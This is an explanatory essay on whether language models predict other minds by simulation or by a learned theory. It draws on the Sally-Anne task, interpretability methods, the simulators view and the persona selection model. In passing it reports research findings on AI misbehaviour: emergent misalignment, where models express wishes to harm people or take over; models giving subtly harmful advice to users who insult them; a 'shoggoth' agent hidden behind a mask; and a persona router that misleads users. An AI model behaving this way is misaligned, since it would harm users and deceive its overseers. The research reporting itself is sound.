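# Simulation or theory: how language models predict other minds

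## Two accounts of mindreading and the question for language models

Mindreading is the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants or feels, and what it will do. Psychologists often call it theory of mind, a name used even by people who doubt that it involves a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives a simple case. Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but that the grocery store still has some. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has just gone out and guess where he is heading. Few people dispute that humans do this constantly, but since the late 1980s philosophers and psychologists have argued about how they do it, mainly over two answers. According to simulation theory, a mindreader uses her own mental processes, fed with pretend inputs, to reproduce what the other person would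 think or decide. According to theory-theory, she draws inferences from general knowledge about how minds work.

The debate now extends to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. These models can continue a story in ways consistent with what each character knows, and they can predict how a user's colleague is likely to take bad news. Philosophers developed the two accounts for creatures that each have one mind and make their own decisions. But a language model can write lines for hundreds of characters, and part of the question is whether it makes any decisions of its own.

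### One chess move, predicted two ways

Suppose a chess player, Ana, wants to know what her opponent will do about a knight she has just attacked.

She might turn the board round in her head. She pretends to want what he wants and to have noticed only what he seems to have noticed, which excludes the trap she has set on the other side of the board. Then she asks herself what to play and decides to retreat the knight. She attributes this decision to him, rather than acting on it herself, and plans around it. She has used the same skill she uses to choose her own moves, and has needed no opinions about chess players in general.

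The clearest mechanical description of this procedure comes from two of its critics, Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*. Normally, a person's beliefs and desires go into a decision-making system, which sends its decisions to the mechanisms that control action. To predict someone else, the person disconnects the system from those mechanisms, so that it runs "off-line", and gives it pretend beliefs and desires that stand in for the other person's. The resulting decision serves as the prediction. It will tend to be right if the two people's decision-making systems are similar and the pretend beliefs and desires are close to the other person's real ones. Ana will predict a beginner badly if she forgets that beginners overlook things she would see at once.

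Or she might reason from what players of that kind tend to do. Cautious club players like to trade pieces when they are ahead, and this man is cautious and ahead, so he will exchange the knight. A spectator who plays poorly could make the same prediction if he had watched enough club chess. Theory-theorists think everyone has knowledge of this sort, most of it far more general than knowledge of chess. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sample principles is roughly that if someone wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to perform the action. Other principles connect what is in front of a person's eyes with what the person sees.

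Alvin Goldman, an early defender of simulation, drew a lasting distinction between the two accounts. Theory-theory describes an information-rich method that relies on stored knowledge about minds, while simulation is process-driven and needs little such knowledge. In a 1989 passage that Davies (1994) quotes at length in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, Goldman argued that a simulation can be accurate with no theory behind it, provided that its process is the same as the target's, or relevantly similar, and that both start from similar states. The person running the simulation does not need to know how the process works.

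An analogy from Stich and Nichols helps to show what simulation requires. An engineer who wants to know how a new aeroplane will behave at a certain speed can calculate the answer from aerodynamic theory, or she can build a model and test it in a wind tunnel. She cannot merely imagine the model in the wind tunnel and watch what happens, because her imagination would have to draw on stored information about aeroplanes, which would amount to using a theory. But someone predicting another person already has a real specimen of the kind of thing she wants to predict, her own mind, and can run it. Simulation theory depends heavily on this fact.

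Asking Ana what she did would not settle which account is right, because both sides allow that the process behind her prediction may be unconscious. Theory-theorists appeal to tacit theory, which is knowledge of general principles that guides a person's inferences even though she may be unable to state it. Davies compares it to knowledge of grammar, since speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ill-formed but very few can say which rule it breaks. Stich and Nichols allow that simulation may also be unconscious, since a person might be aware only of the resulting prediction.

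People sometimes mix the two methods. Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, considers a walker with a puddle in his path. An observer could predict that the walker will go around it from the generalization that people tend to avoid puddles. Gordon doubts that he learned this generalization by watching people meet puddles, and thinks he more likely projected his own wish to stay dry. He then asks what a runner in a hundred-metre race would do about a puddle on the track. He has no rule for this case, so he weighs his own competing wishes to win and to stay dry, and his answer depends on whether it is a practice run. Davies mentions other mixtures. A person might use simulation to generate guesses about others and a tacit theory to check them, or might extract a theory over the years from the results of many simulations.

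### How the debate began

Robert Gordon has traced the idea of understanding others by imaginative re-enactment to David Hume and Adam Smith's writing on sympathy. The current debate dates from 1986, when Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". Both attacked the standard assumption since the 1960s that people understand each other through an implicit theory. Goldman joined them in 1989. In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) names efficiency as one of the first motives for the simulation account. A brain that could use itself as a stand-in for similar systems would not need to acquire and store a general theory of them.

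The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman defended the opposing view, theory-theory, in 1992. They argued that children build a theory of mind much as scientists build theories, by collecting evidence and revising hypotheses that fail. Other theory-theorists think the core of the theory is innate and matures by itself. By 1992 much of the debate was about young children, and about one experiment in particular.

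### The Sally-Anne task

In a false-belief task, participants predict what someone who missed a change in the world will think or do. The best-known version is in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985), which adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. An experimenter shows a child two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally puts a marble into her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks, "Where will Sally look for her marble?"

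The right answer is the basket, even though the marble is no longer there. To avoid misreading a wrong answer, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who gets both right has followed the story and remembered it. In a second trial the marble ends up in the experimenter's pocket, so the experimenter can tell if a child simply likes pointing at the box.

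All 61 children answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed both trials, as did 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children. The 16 autistic children who failed all pointed to where the marble really was. They assumed Sally knew what they knew. This is an egocentric error, which means wrongly attributing one's own knowledge, preferences or habits to someone else.

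As Davies explains, following the psychologist Paul Harris, researchers adopted false-belief tasks because a child could succeed at many easier prediction tasks by assuming that everyone else thinks exactly as she does. This is the crudest kind of simulation, and it gives the wrong answer on a false-belief task, so a child who passes must be doing something more. Simulation theorists hold that the older child pretends to have seen only what Sally saw, and then decides where to look. Theory-theorists hold that the older child has learned that people go on believing what they last saw until something corrects them, and that they act on what they believe. Gopnik and Wellman attributed the improvement at around age four to a change of theory, while Harris attributed it to more flexible imagination. Davies judged that each side could give a principled account of the results, so a pass does not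 decide between them.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a whole word or a fragment. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a Llama model that uses four tokens for "Colosseum". Surrounding software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build up a paragraph.

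Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers refines using two kinds of component. The numbers at a given layer and position are called activations. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so the numbers at the word "she" can reflect that "she" is Sally. Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the numbers at one position at a time. Each component adds its result to the current list. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the MLP's update as replacing the current list *h* with *h* + MLP(*h*). Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token. No part of the design is reserved for other people's beliefs, so if a model tracks where Sally thinks her marble is, it does so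 with the same general-purpose components that handle spelling and French.

Those components get their abilities from training, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes in two phases. In the first, pre-training, the model is trained to predict how documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum arguments continue, which produces a base model. Predicting such text well takes more than a feel for phrasing. For example, being able to multiply helps in continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28. The paper also shows a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been seeking the same job for months. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what David wants and the fact that Linda doesn't know it.

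A base model will continue any text, including a transcript in which a user asks questions and a helpful AI answers them. In post-training, developers give the model many such dialogues and adjust it so that the AI's responses become more helpful and accurate and less harmful. The AI character in these dialogues, called the Assistant, is one of many personas the network can produce, though by far the most heavily trained. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a character the network could already simulate, but the Assistant is a character whether or not they are right about that.

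### Looking inside: probes and interventions

Researchers can't directly observe the intermediate steps in a child's reasoning between Anne's move and Sally's return, but they can record every number a language model computes. They can use this record in two basic ways.

Probing tests what information the activations contain. Suppose a researcher writes a thousand stories like Sally's and lets Sally watch the marble move in half of them. She runs the model on each story, saves the activations at the last word, and trains a small classifier to sort the two halves from those activations alone. If the classifier also sorts new stories correctly, the activations carry information about what Sally saw. However, *Undercurrent* (2026) mentions a familiar pitfall: the classifier may learn to solve the task itself instead of reading off a solution already present. A network can also contain information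 that doesn't affect what it does.

Causal intervention addresses that last worry. The researcher changes chosen activations while the model is running and checks whether its answer changes. In activation patching, she might save activations from a story in which Sally sees the move and insert them while the model processes the story in which Sally does not. If the answer changes from "basket" to "box", those activations helped produce it. She can also delete information. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), the experimenters remove the parts of the activations that lie along directions found by a probe. They then do the same with an equal number of random directions, because removing almost anything might do some damage.

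*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites a warning from the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda that patching reveals a causal contribution under one particular setup but does not explain the whole algorithm. Moreover, a simulator and a theorist both need to represent Sally's false belief somewhere, so finding that representation and showing that the model uses it would rule out some shallow tricks but would not favor either account.

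### The network and the Assistant

People who ask whether a language model simulates other minds may mean either of two things, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

They may be asking how the network, given a story about Linda and David, arrives at David's next line. The same question arises for any character in any text, including the Assistant. When a chatbot replies to a user, the network produces the Assistant's next line in much the way it would produce David's.

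Or they may be asking about the Assistant. A user might describe her sister and ask how the sister will react to a cancelled holiday. The Assistant has, or at least displays, preferences and habits of its own, and would have its own characteristic reaction to a cancelled plan. Does it predict the sister's reaction by starting from its own and adjusting, or by using general knowledge about sisters and holidays? The same question applies to its guesses about the user, or about another AI it has to cooperate with.

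A character in a novel can predict someone's behavior by one method while the novelist writes that prediction by another. A detective who works out a suspect's next move aloud, from maxims about what guilty men do, is using a theory. The novelist may have found the detective's lines by imagining herself into the part, which is simulation, or by following the conventions of the genre, which is neither simulation nor theory. We can't tell from the detective's speech how she wrote it. Similarly, an Assistant that writes "people in her position usually feel relieved" has stated a generalization, but the network may have produced that sentence by any method.

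The difference affects how to interpret an experiment. A researcher can test how the network predicts text by giving a base model the marble story, cut off at "Sally will look for her marble in the", and seeing which word comes next. If she instead asks a chat model where Sally will look, she gets the Assistant's opinion, which the network produces as part of a dialogue. The answers may agree, but simulation theory involves using one's "own" decision-making, and it is much easier to say what that means for the Assistant, which makes choices in the course of its work, than for a network whose only output is a set of probabilities.

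### Why a correct answer does not reveal the method

When language models began to pass false-belief tasks, some researchers concluded that the models had a theory of mind and others concluded that they did not. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think the two groups were often answering different questions. One question is whether a model infers the same mental states from someone's actions as a person would, and the other is whether it does so by the same computation. Matching outputs is necessary for matching computations but far from sufficient.

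Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as a person working with pencil and paper, as long as the table contains them. (They concede that people also know some products by heart.) If the program's makers add an entry each time it fails, its scores will improve without any change in its method. Hu and colleagues fear that something similar happens when companies keep updating their models on published test questions. They also discuss the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognizes itself by touching a mark on its own forehead. They imagine an engineer who hears of the test and programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Nobody should conclude that the robot recognizes itself because it passes.

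Shortcuts can be less obvious. In one example, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there. Researchers therefore change the details of a story to see whether models still succeed. In a standard story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and so believes the label. When experimenters made the bag transparent, several models that had passed the original still answered "chocolate".

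Hu and colleagues favour tests aimed at computation, but they warn against reading too much into such failures. The altered story also requires the model to apply what it knows about transparent plastic, so a model may fail even if it understands Sam. Human volunteers also did worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. The models in these studies are several generations old. GPT-4, which solved 75% of one set of false-belief tasks, matching six-year-olds, came out in 2023. Later models will probably score higher, but their scores alone will not show how they solve the tasks.

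Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model uses the same computation as people from the stronger claim that this computation is theory-like, and they list simulation as one alternative. Researchers have not agreed on whether people use simulation or theory, so proving that a model works just as people do would not settle which one the model uses. A model might also simulate or theorize in a way no human does.

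Even a precise mathematical model of human mindreading can fit both accounts. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that observers infer a person's goal by running planning in reverse, working back from the path the person takes to the goal that would make that path sensible. They intended this as a formal version of theory-theory, in which the observer inverts a theory of how people plan. But as Gordon points out, they acknowledged that the model would explain the data equally well if the observer inverted her own planning process instead.

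The two accounts differ in what they predict when something disrupts the observer's own planning. If she uses her own planner to understand others, her predictions about them should get worse along with her plans, but they need not if she relies on a separate store of knowledge. Gordon finds a hint of reuse in "motor contagion", the interference people show when they make one movement while watching someone else make another. It suggests that acting and interpreting compete for the same machinery. Such evidence is indirect in people, but in a language model a researcher can change the activations that drive the Assistant's own choices and check whether its predictions about other agents change too.

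## The case that language models simulate the people they predict

A language model learns by predicting text that people wrote, and many researchers describe the result as a simulator of people. On this simulator view, the model is a general engine for producing the behaviour of many personas and is not itself one of them. The view explains a good deal about how chatbots behave. If it also supported simulation theory, the model would seem to predict people by simulating them, and an experiment on the activations behind the Assistant's choices might be unnecessary. Whether it does depends on a further step, which proponents of the view have mostly not tried to defend.

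### A learned rule and the characters it produces

The view takes its name from "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. The essay is about how to classify GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. GPT-3 didn't fit the categories mostly used by people who worried about advanced AI, which were agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions, and tools that carry out set tasks. Depending on the opening text, it could write a smuggler's plans or the plans of the officer trying to catch him, and its training did not favor either one's goals.

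janus compared the model to physics. The laws of physics take the present state of the world and give the odds of what comes next. A language model applies a learned rule of the same kind to text, one token at a time. janus called the rule the simulator and the characters who appear as the text grows the simulacra. People obey the laws of physics in everything they do, but the laws don't want what people want. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that physics has not mastered the course material. In the same way, a wrong answer from GPT-3 reflects on the character who happened to be answering, and a different opening may produce a character who gets it right.

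Part of the case comes from how language models are trained. During pre-training, the penalty on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a character succeeds. If a villain in a story is about to fail through overconfidence, the model minimizes its penalty by predicting that he fails. janus concluded that a predictor can produce agents with any goals, at any level of competence up to its own.

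### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022) makes this case more precisely in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He starts from a standard picture in which a person has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces an utterance. The model is trained only on the utterances. Andreas claims that, in learning to predict them, models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. He also claims that these representations shape what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind shapes what she writes.

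He illustrates this with an encyclopedia by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author, who lists things he believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them, without telling it who had written what. An ideal predictor of the next proposition *x*, given the article so far *c*, would calculate

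P(*x* | *c*) = Σₐ P(*a* | *c*) × P(*x* | *a*)

where *a* runs over the three types of author. The first factor is a judgement about who is writing, and the second is what an author of that type would write.

Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type. A probe could identify the author's type from the activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote as an A-type author 89% of the time. The network could write like someone with a coherent set of beliefs, even though the network as a whole had no such set.

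The formula doesn't specify how a model arrives at the second factor, P(*x* | *a*), and simulation theory and theory-theory disagree only about this. In the encyclopedia, an author's output is a selection from a fixed list, so the network never has to reason on anyone's behalf. With a human author, it might re-create the author's reasoning, as simulation theory holds, or apply generalizations about authors of that kind, as theory-theory holds.

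Andreas also gives examples from GPT-3 in which a character reasons about physics. In one passage Pat, a physicist, watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber and predicts that they will fall at the same rate. In a variant, Pat has never seen the demonstration and predicts that the ball will land first, and the text then explains why that is wrong. The finished passage distinguishes Pat's mistaken belief from the actual physics, as a false-belief task requires. But Andreas thought the models of 2022 had only narrow aspects of belief and desire, useful for particular tasks.

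### Role play without a fixed role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) aims to describe chatbots in everyday psychological terms without mistaking them for people. It proposes that a chatbot plays a character. A chatbot playing a helpful assistant will say that the capital of France is Paris, because such a character would say so. If its training data ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, it may name France as the champions, as a well-informed person would have done in 2018.

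Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than the actor that "role play" suggests, who has studied one part in advance. They describe the model as maintaining a "superposition" of simulacra, a range of characters that all fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others.

Shanahan and colleagues explain this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. A person who had picked an object at the start could not do this. Similarly, a chatbot halfway through a conversation may not have settled on exactly which character it is playing. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot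 could avoid the problem in the game by recording its choice in text hidden from the user. Many current models do write hidden reasoning.

"Role play with large language models" describes chatbot behaviour as "role-play all the way down", since the simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own behind the characters. The paper takes no position on whether a model represents its simulacra internally, because it aims only to provide a vocabulary for behaviour. An argument for simulation theory also needs a claim about what happens inside the model.

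### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic credit janus, Andreas and Shanahan's group with the main ideas behind their persona selection model. They claim that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that a chatbot's user mostly interacts with one of these, the Assistant, which post-training has refined. If they are right, one should predict what the chatbot will do by asking what the Assistant is like.

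Marks and colleagues discuss a story about Linda and David written by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. David puts his own ambitions first and gives Linda a lukewarm reference, which leaves her with little chance of the job. Marks and colleagues say that the network has to model the intentions of the story's implied author as well as the two characters' minds, and they compare it to a novelist who must understand her characters psychologically. But a novelist could come up with the lukewarm reference, which lets David protect himself without openly refusing a friend, either by simulating him or by drawing on general knowledge of rivals.

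The model also accounts for some odd habits. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant sometimes sounds human because the network builds it from personas that are mostly human.

### From personas to simulation theory

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly draws a parallel between language models and simulation theory. People who simulate others take up a perspective and say what someone in that position would probably say, and language models often seem to do the same when they write as a character. This parallel suggests an argument with five steps.

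1. To predict a speaker's text well, a model has to produce what that speaker would produce.
2. Models can do this for a great many speakers, including some they have met only in the prompt.
3. So a model that is asked what someone will do can run that person as a persona, see what the persona does, and report the result.
4. When models predict people, this is how they do it. They work from the person's information and aims to a decision, and do not rely on general knowledge of how such people behave.
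5. Predicting someone in this way is what simulation theory describes, so models predict people by simulation.

Step 1 is close to a definition of good prediction, provided "produce" means only "arrive at the same words". The evidence for step 2 is now overwhelming. Step 5 holds only if "simulate" means the same thing in both literatures, which is open to question. Step 4 is the premise that needs independent evidence, because the first three steps establish only what a model can do and don't support a claim about how it does it.

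*Agentic Large Language Models* objects that human simulation seems to presuppose a body and a mental and emotional life, and that it is hard to imagine what would take their place in a language model. A defender could answer that predicting a chess move or a lukewarm reference requires a way of making decisions more than a body. That answer is less convincing for predictions about grief or hunger.

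### Following one prompt

Suppose a user writes that an airline has just cancelled her sister Mara's holiday. Mara saved for it through a hard year and hates it when people fuss over her. The user asks a chat model how Mara will take the news.

The network receives this as a transcript in which the Assistant speaks next, so it has to predict the Assistant's words rather than Mara's. Steps 1 and 2 are about the speaker of a text, and Mara isn't speaking. A model could therefore be very good at producing the Assistant's opinions of people without simulating those people.

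The Assistant might still reach its prediction by simulating Mara. Before answering, it may write a scene in its reasoning in which Mara reads the airline's email, tells her sister that it's fine, and spends the evening looking at other flights. The network produces Mara's part as it would in a story, and the Assistant then tells the user that Mara will probably play it down and rebook by herself. Much as Ana did when she turned the chessboard round in her head, the Assistant starts from Mara's situation, generates a decision, and attributes that decision to Mara.

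But the model might instead reason that people who dislike fuss tend to make light of disappointments, especially in front of family, and apply that to Mara. The user would get the same answer, reached the way theory-theorists describe. Or the model might write out no reasoning and simply begin its reply, "She'll probably say it's fine." In that case all the computation would have happened inside the network's layers, and the transcript wouldn't show whether it was simulation or theory.

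Even the sketched scene is weaker evidence than it looks. The network may have produced Mara's lines from general knowledge of how proud people talk, most of it learned from novels. The scene would then read as a simulation, but the network would have used a theory to write it. Hu and colleagues distinguish matching people's answers from matching their computations, and that distinction applies to every line Mara speaks.

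Andreas gives a reason to doubt that a network can do much reasoning for a character in a single step. Planning programs typically search through branching options for as long as the problem requires, but a language model has a fixed number of layers to produce each token. He mentions written intermediate steps as a partial remedy, and models now write them at great length. If a model does think through Mara's options, it may well do some of that thinking in words.

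### What training does to a persona

The most striking evidence for personas comes from experiments in which changing one narrow behaviour of a model also changes many others. Marks and colleagues discuss work by Jan Betley and others, who trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In a related experiment, models trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

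According to the persona selection model, training on a response makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. For example, training it to slip security holes into a stranger's program should make it less like a kind and competent helper, because someone who does that probably isn't one. Training it to use obsolete bird names should make it more like a person from the nineteenth century, because someone who uses those names may well be living then.

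The same idea explains why a technique called inoculation prompting works. Developers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's request to ask for it. The model then learns to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general, because writing it is now just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare a child praised for bullying with one praised for playing a bully in the school play.

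The persona account would arguably have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have been in character. This objection has some force, although the insecure code in the experiment looked more deliberate than ordinary carelessness. The bird names are harder to dismiss as evidence for the persona account.

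These results are good evidence that a network ties traits together into characters, but much weaker evidence about mindreading. Marks and colleagues' explanation sounds like theory-theory. They treat each training example as evidence that makes some hypotheses about what kind of character the Assistant is more likely and others less likely. "People who sabotage code tend to be malicious" is a generalization about people, and a network could use it to choose a persona without simulating anyone.

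More recent experiments complicate the picture. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained chat models on short stories about human characters, then tested the Assistant in ordinary conversations. In one set of stories, a helpful character starts talking about bees whenever someone tells him not to do something, while a dismissive character in the same position talks about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals in case one was easier to learn. After training, when a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%.

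Harmful habits spread from fictional characters to the Assistant in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. The Assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a user who insulted it, and never when the user stayed polite.

The persona selection model does not obviously predict this. The stories are about humans, so they give no direct evidence about the Assistant's character, and there is probably no familiar type of person who brings up bees on hearing the word "don't". *Story Imprinting* explains the result as the network matching internal states. When its state in a conversation is similar enough to its state at the point in the stories where a helpful character has just heard "don't", it produces what came next in the stories.

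Another of these experiments comes closer to mindreading. The stories hint only through body language, such as fingers that pause over the keyboard, that a character dislikes working on spreadsheets. She still gives good advice about spreadsheets. After training on these stories, the Assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the character seems to enjoy spreadsheets.

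So the network picked up an unstated attitude, which then affected the Assistant's choices. A simulation theorist should find this link between how a model understands others and how its Assistant decides encouraging. But the influence runs from the character to the Assistant, and simulation theory requires the opposite, that the Assistant's way of deciding shapes predictions about the character. The result also has a theory-like explanation. The network may have learned that helpful people dislike spreadsheets, and may count the Assistant as a helpful person.

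### Predictors and imitators

The best-known objection to the simulator view is that a system trained to predict text need not imitate whatever produced it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made this argument about models like GPT in 2023, adding that prediction can be harder than imitation. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the password it came from. A hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a password and practically impossible to turn back into one. The person who made the page already had the passwords and only had to compute the hashes. Re-creating those steps would not help a model that reads from left to right, because it sees each hash first and would have to break the code to predict the password.

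Critics of janus's essay took this further. An ordinary simulator steps a system forward in time, as a weather program does with the atmosphere. The critics saw no reason to think that a language model does this with the person whose text it continues, and thought that much of its work must be plain problem-solving. Even human actors do a lot that isn't simulation. An actor reads up on the period, notices that a scene will be hard to perform, or solves the character's problem with his own knowledge and then works out how the character could have found the solution. A language model might predict Mara in much the same way.

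The essay's defenders replied that the simulation is of the text, and that the critics had misunderstood this. Each new token moves the text forward one step in time, and the network supplies the rule for getting from one step to the next. This leaves open how the network works out each token, and the defenders mostly agreed that it probably doesn't do so by running a small model of a person. They also thought the view was useful in practice, because one can guess how a base model will continue a document by asking who or what most likely wrote it so far, and what they would write next.

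The critics thought this advice came close to restating the training task. One could predict that a chess program will choose a move likely to win, without learning anything about how it finds one. Models have since outdone people at many tasks, though some readers had drawn the stronger conclusion from the essay that a model could never outdo the people it imitates.

The defenders' reply is good, but it doesn't help the argument for simulation theory. As they understand it, the simulator view is compatible with any method of choosing the next token, including the use of a tacit theory of how people behave. The stronger version of the view would support step 4, but it is a claim about the network's internal workings, and the fact that the network learned by prediction does not establish it.

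### How much of the behaviour comes from personas

People who accept the persona selection model still disagree about how much it explains, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, in which the network is an alien agent with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. At the other end is the view that the network is like a neutral operating system that runs characters, and that any goals belong to the characters.

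The "router" falls between these. It is a fairly simple mechanism, acquired in post-training, that chooses which persona speaks. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the chatbot would mislead its users even though neither character lied.

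Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter, but some of it counts against the extreme views. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as part of a computer file. A hidden agent pursuing its own agenda would presumably have done something else.

Another experiment is evidence against the opposite extreme. A user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks, one the Assistant likes and one it strongly dislikes, about poisoning a city's water supply. A coin toss will decide between them, and the text breaks off just before the user announces the result. In one case, where heads meant the task the Assistant liked, the network continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variations, the post-trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model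 usually gave each side about even odds.

These were the user's words, so a pure predictor of what users write should have shown no preference. The network itself may have come to share the Assistant's preferences, which fits the shoggoth view. It may have learned to tell stories in which the Assistant gets what it wants. Or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, which is compatible with the operating-system view.

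This dispute matters for mindreading because the five-step argument covers only what a model does through personas. Marks and colleagues note that networks starting from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. They think enough reinforcement learning might also give a chat model abilities that depend little on any persona, although in 2025 they saw no sign that personas were becoming a worse guide to how chatbots behave.

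If that happened, such a model could still be a simulator in Goldman's sense. The game-playing program AlphaZero has no personas, but when it looks ahead, it uses the same network to suggest its own moves and its opponent's.

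## The case that language models apply a learned theory of minds

AlphaZero can use its own way of choosing moves to predict its opponent's. A child could plausibly use her own decision-making to predict where Sally will look for the marble, because she has wanted things and reached for them for years before she can answer that question. A language model starts training with random parameters and no way of making decisions, and it learns to predict what other people wrote before it learns to make any decisions of its own.

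Theory-theorists can use this to support their view. Stich and Nichols's engineer could make predictions without knowing aerodynamics only because she had a model aeroplane to test in a wind tunnel. A new network has no human mind to test, but it has a very large library full of explanations of what people do. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes fairy tales, novels and film scripts as large training sets for theory of mind. "Little Red Riding Hood", for example, tells the reader what the girl believes about the figure in the bed, what the wolf wants, and how these lead each of them to act.

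In almost every document that has people in it, they act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Training a network to predict all these documents with the same components should therefore favor learning the general connection between belief and action. Learning only how wolves and grandmothers behave would help little, because few documents contain either. A network that learned the general connection would base its predictions on acquired information about minds, as theory-theory says.

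The argument is strong as far as it goes, but acquired information need not amount to a theory. Training might also give a network something like its own way of making decisions, which it could then reuse. (Whether that would be simulation, and whether any simulator embodies a tacit theory anyway, are separate questions.)

### When knowledge counts as a theory

Suppose Steve's neighbour has noticed that he goes to the grocery store most Saturday mornings. She can predict where he will be next Saturday, but she has no theory of why he goes.

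Gopnik and Wellman, restating a position they first defended some twenty years earlier, distinguish theories from other knowledge by their structure, their function and the way they change. A theory is a coherent, abstract and causal representation of some part of the world, and it often refers to things nobody can observe, such as Steve's belief that he has run out of bananas. A theory of mind includes this belief because it links what Steve saw to what he did through causal laws. Seeing an empty bowl produces the belief, which together with his wish for a banana sends him to the store.

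Because the belief is a separate link in this chain, the theory also covers situations that nobody has observed. If Steve's sister texts him that there are bananas in the car, the theory predicts that he will turn round, whereas the neighbour's record of Saturdays gives her no reason to expect this.

Finally, people revise a theory when its predictions fail. In one experiment, researchers showed children who did not yet understand false beliefs that their predictions were wrong, because someone who sees a closed sweet box says there are sweets inside even when there are none. A month later, these children were more likely to understand false beliefs than children who had not seen the evidence.

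Language models also change in response to failed predictions, and pre-training consists almost entirely of this, but it is weak evidence that they have learned a theory because spam filters do the same. It matters more whether a model represents Steve's belief separately from the facts and from his behaviour, and whether it connects that belief to causes and effects in a way that carries over to new cases.

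### Inverse planning, with numbers

Inverse planning, the method that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed, gives theory-theory a precise form. The observer sees an action and reasons back to the mental states behind it, using Bayes' rule:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

The last factor is how likely the observer thought each combination of beliefs and desires was before seeing the action. The factor before it is how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to act that way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two factors for every combination and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

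Suppose Steve wants either a banana or a biscuit, and an observer thinks these equally likely. Steve knows there are biscuits in the cupboard. Whichever he wants, the observer thinks there is a 20% chance he believes there are no bananas at home. Then she sees him set off for the store.

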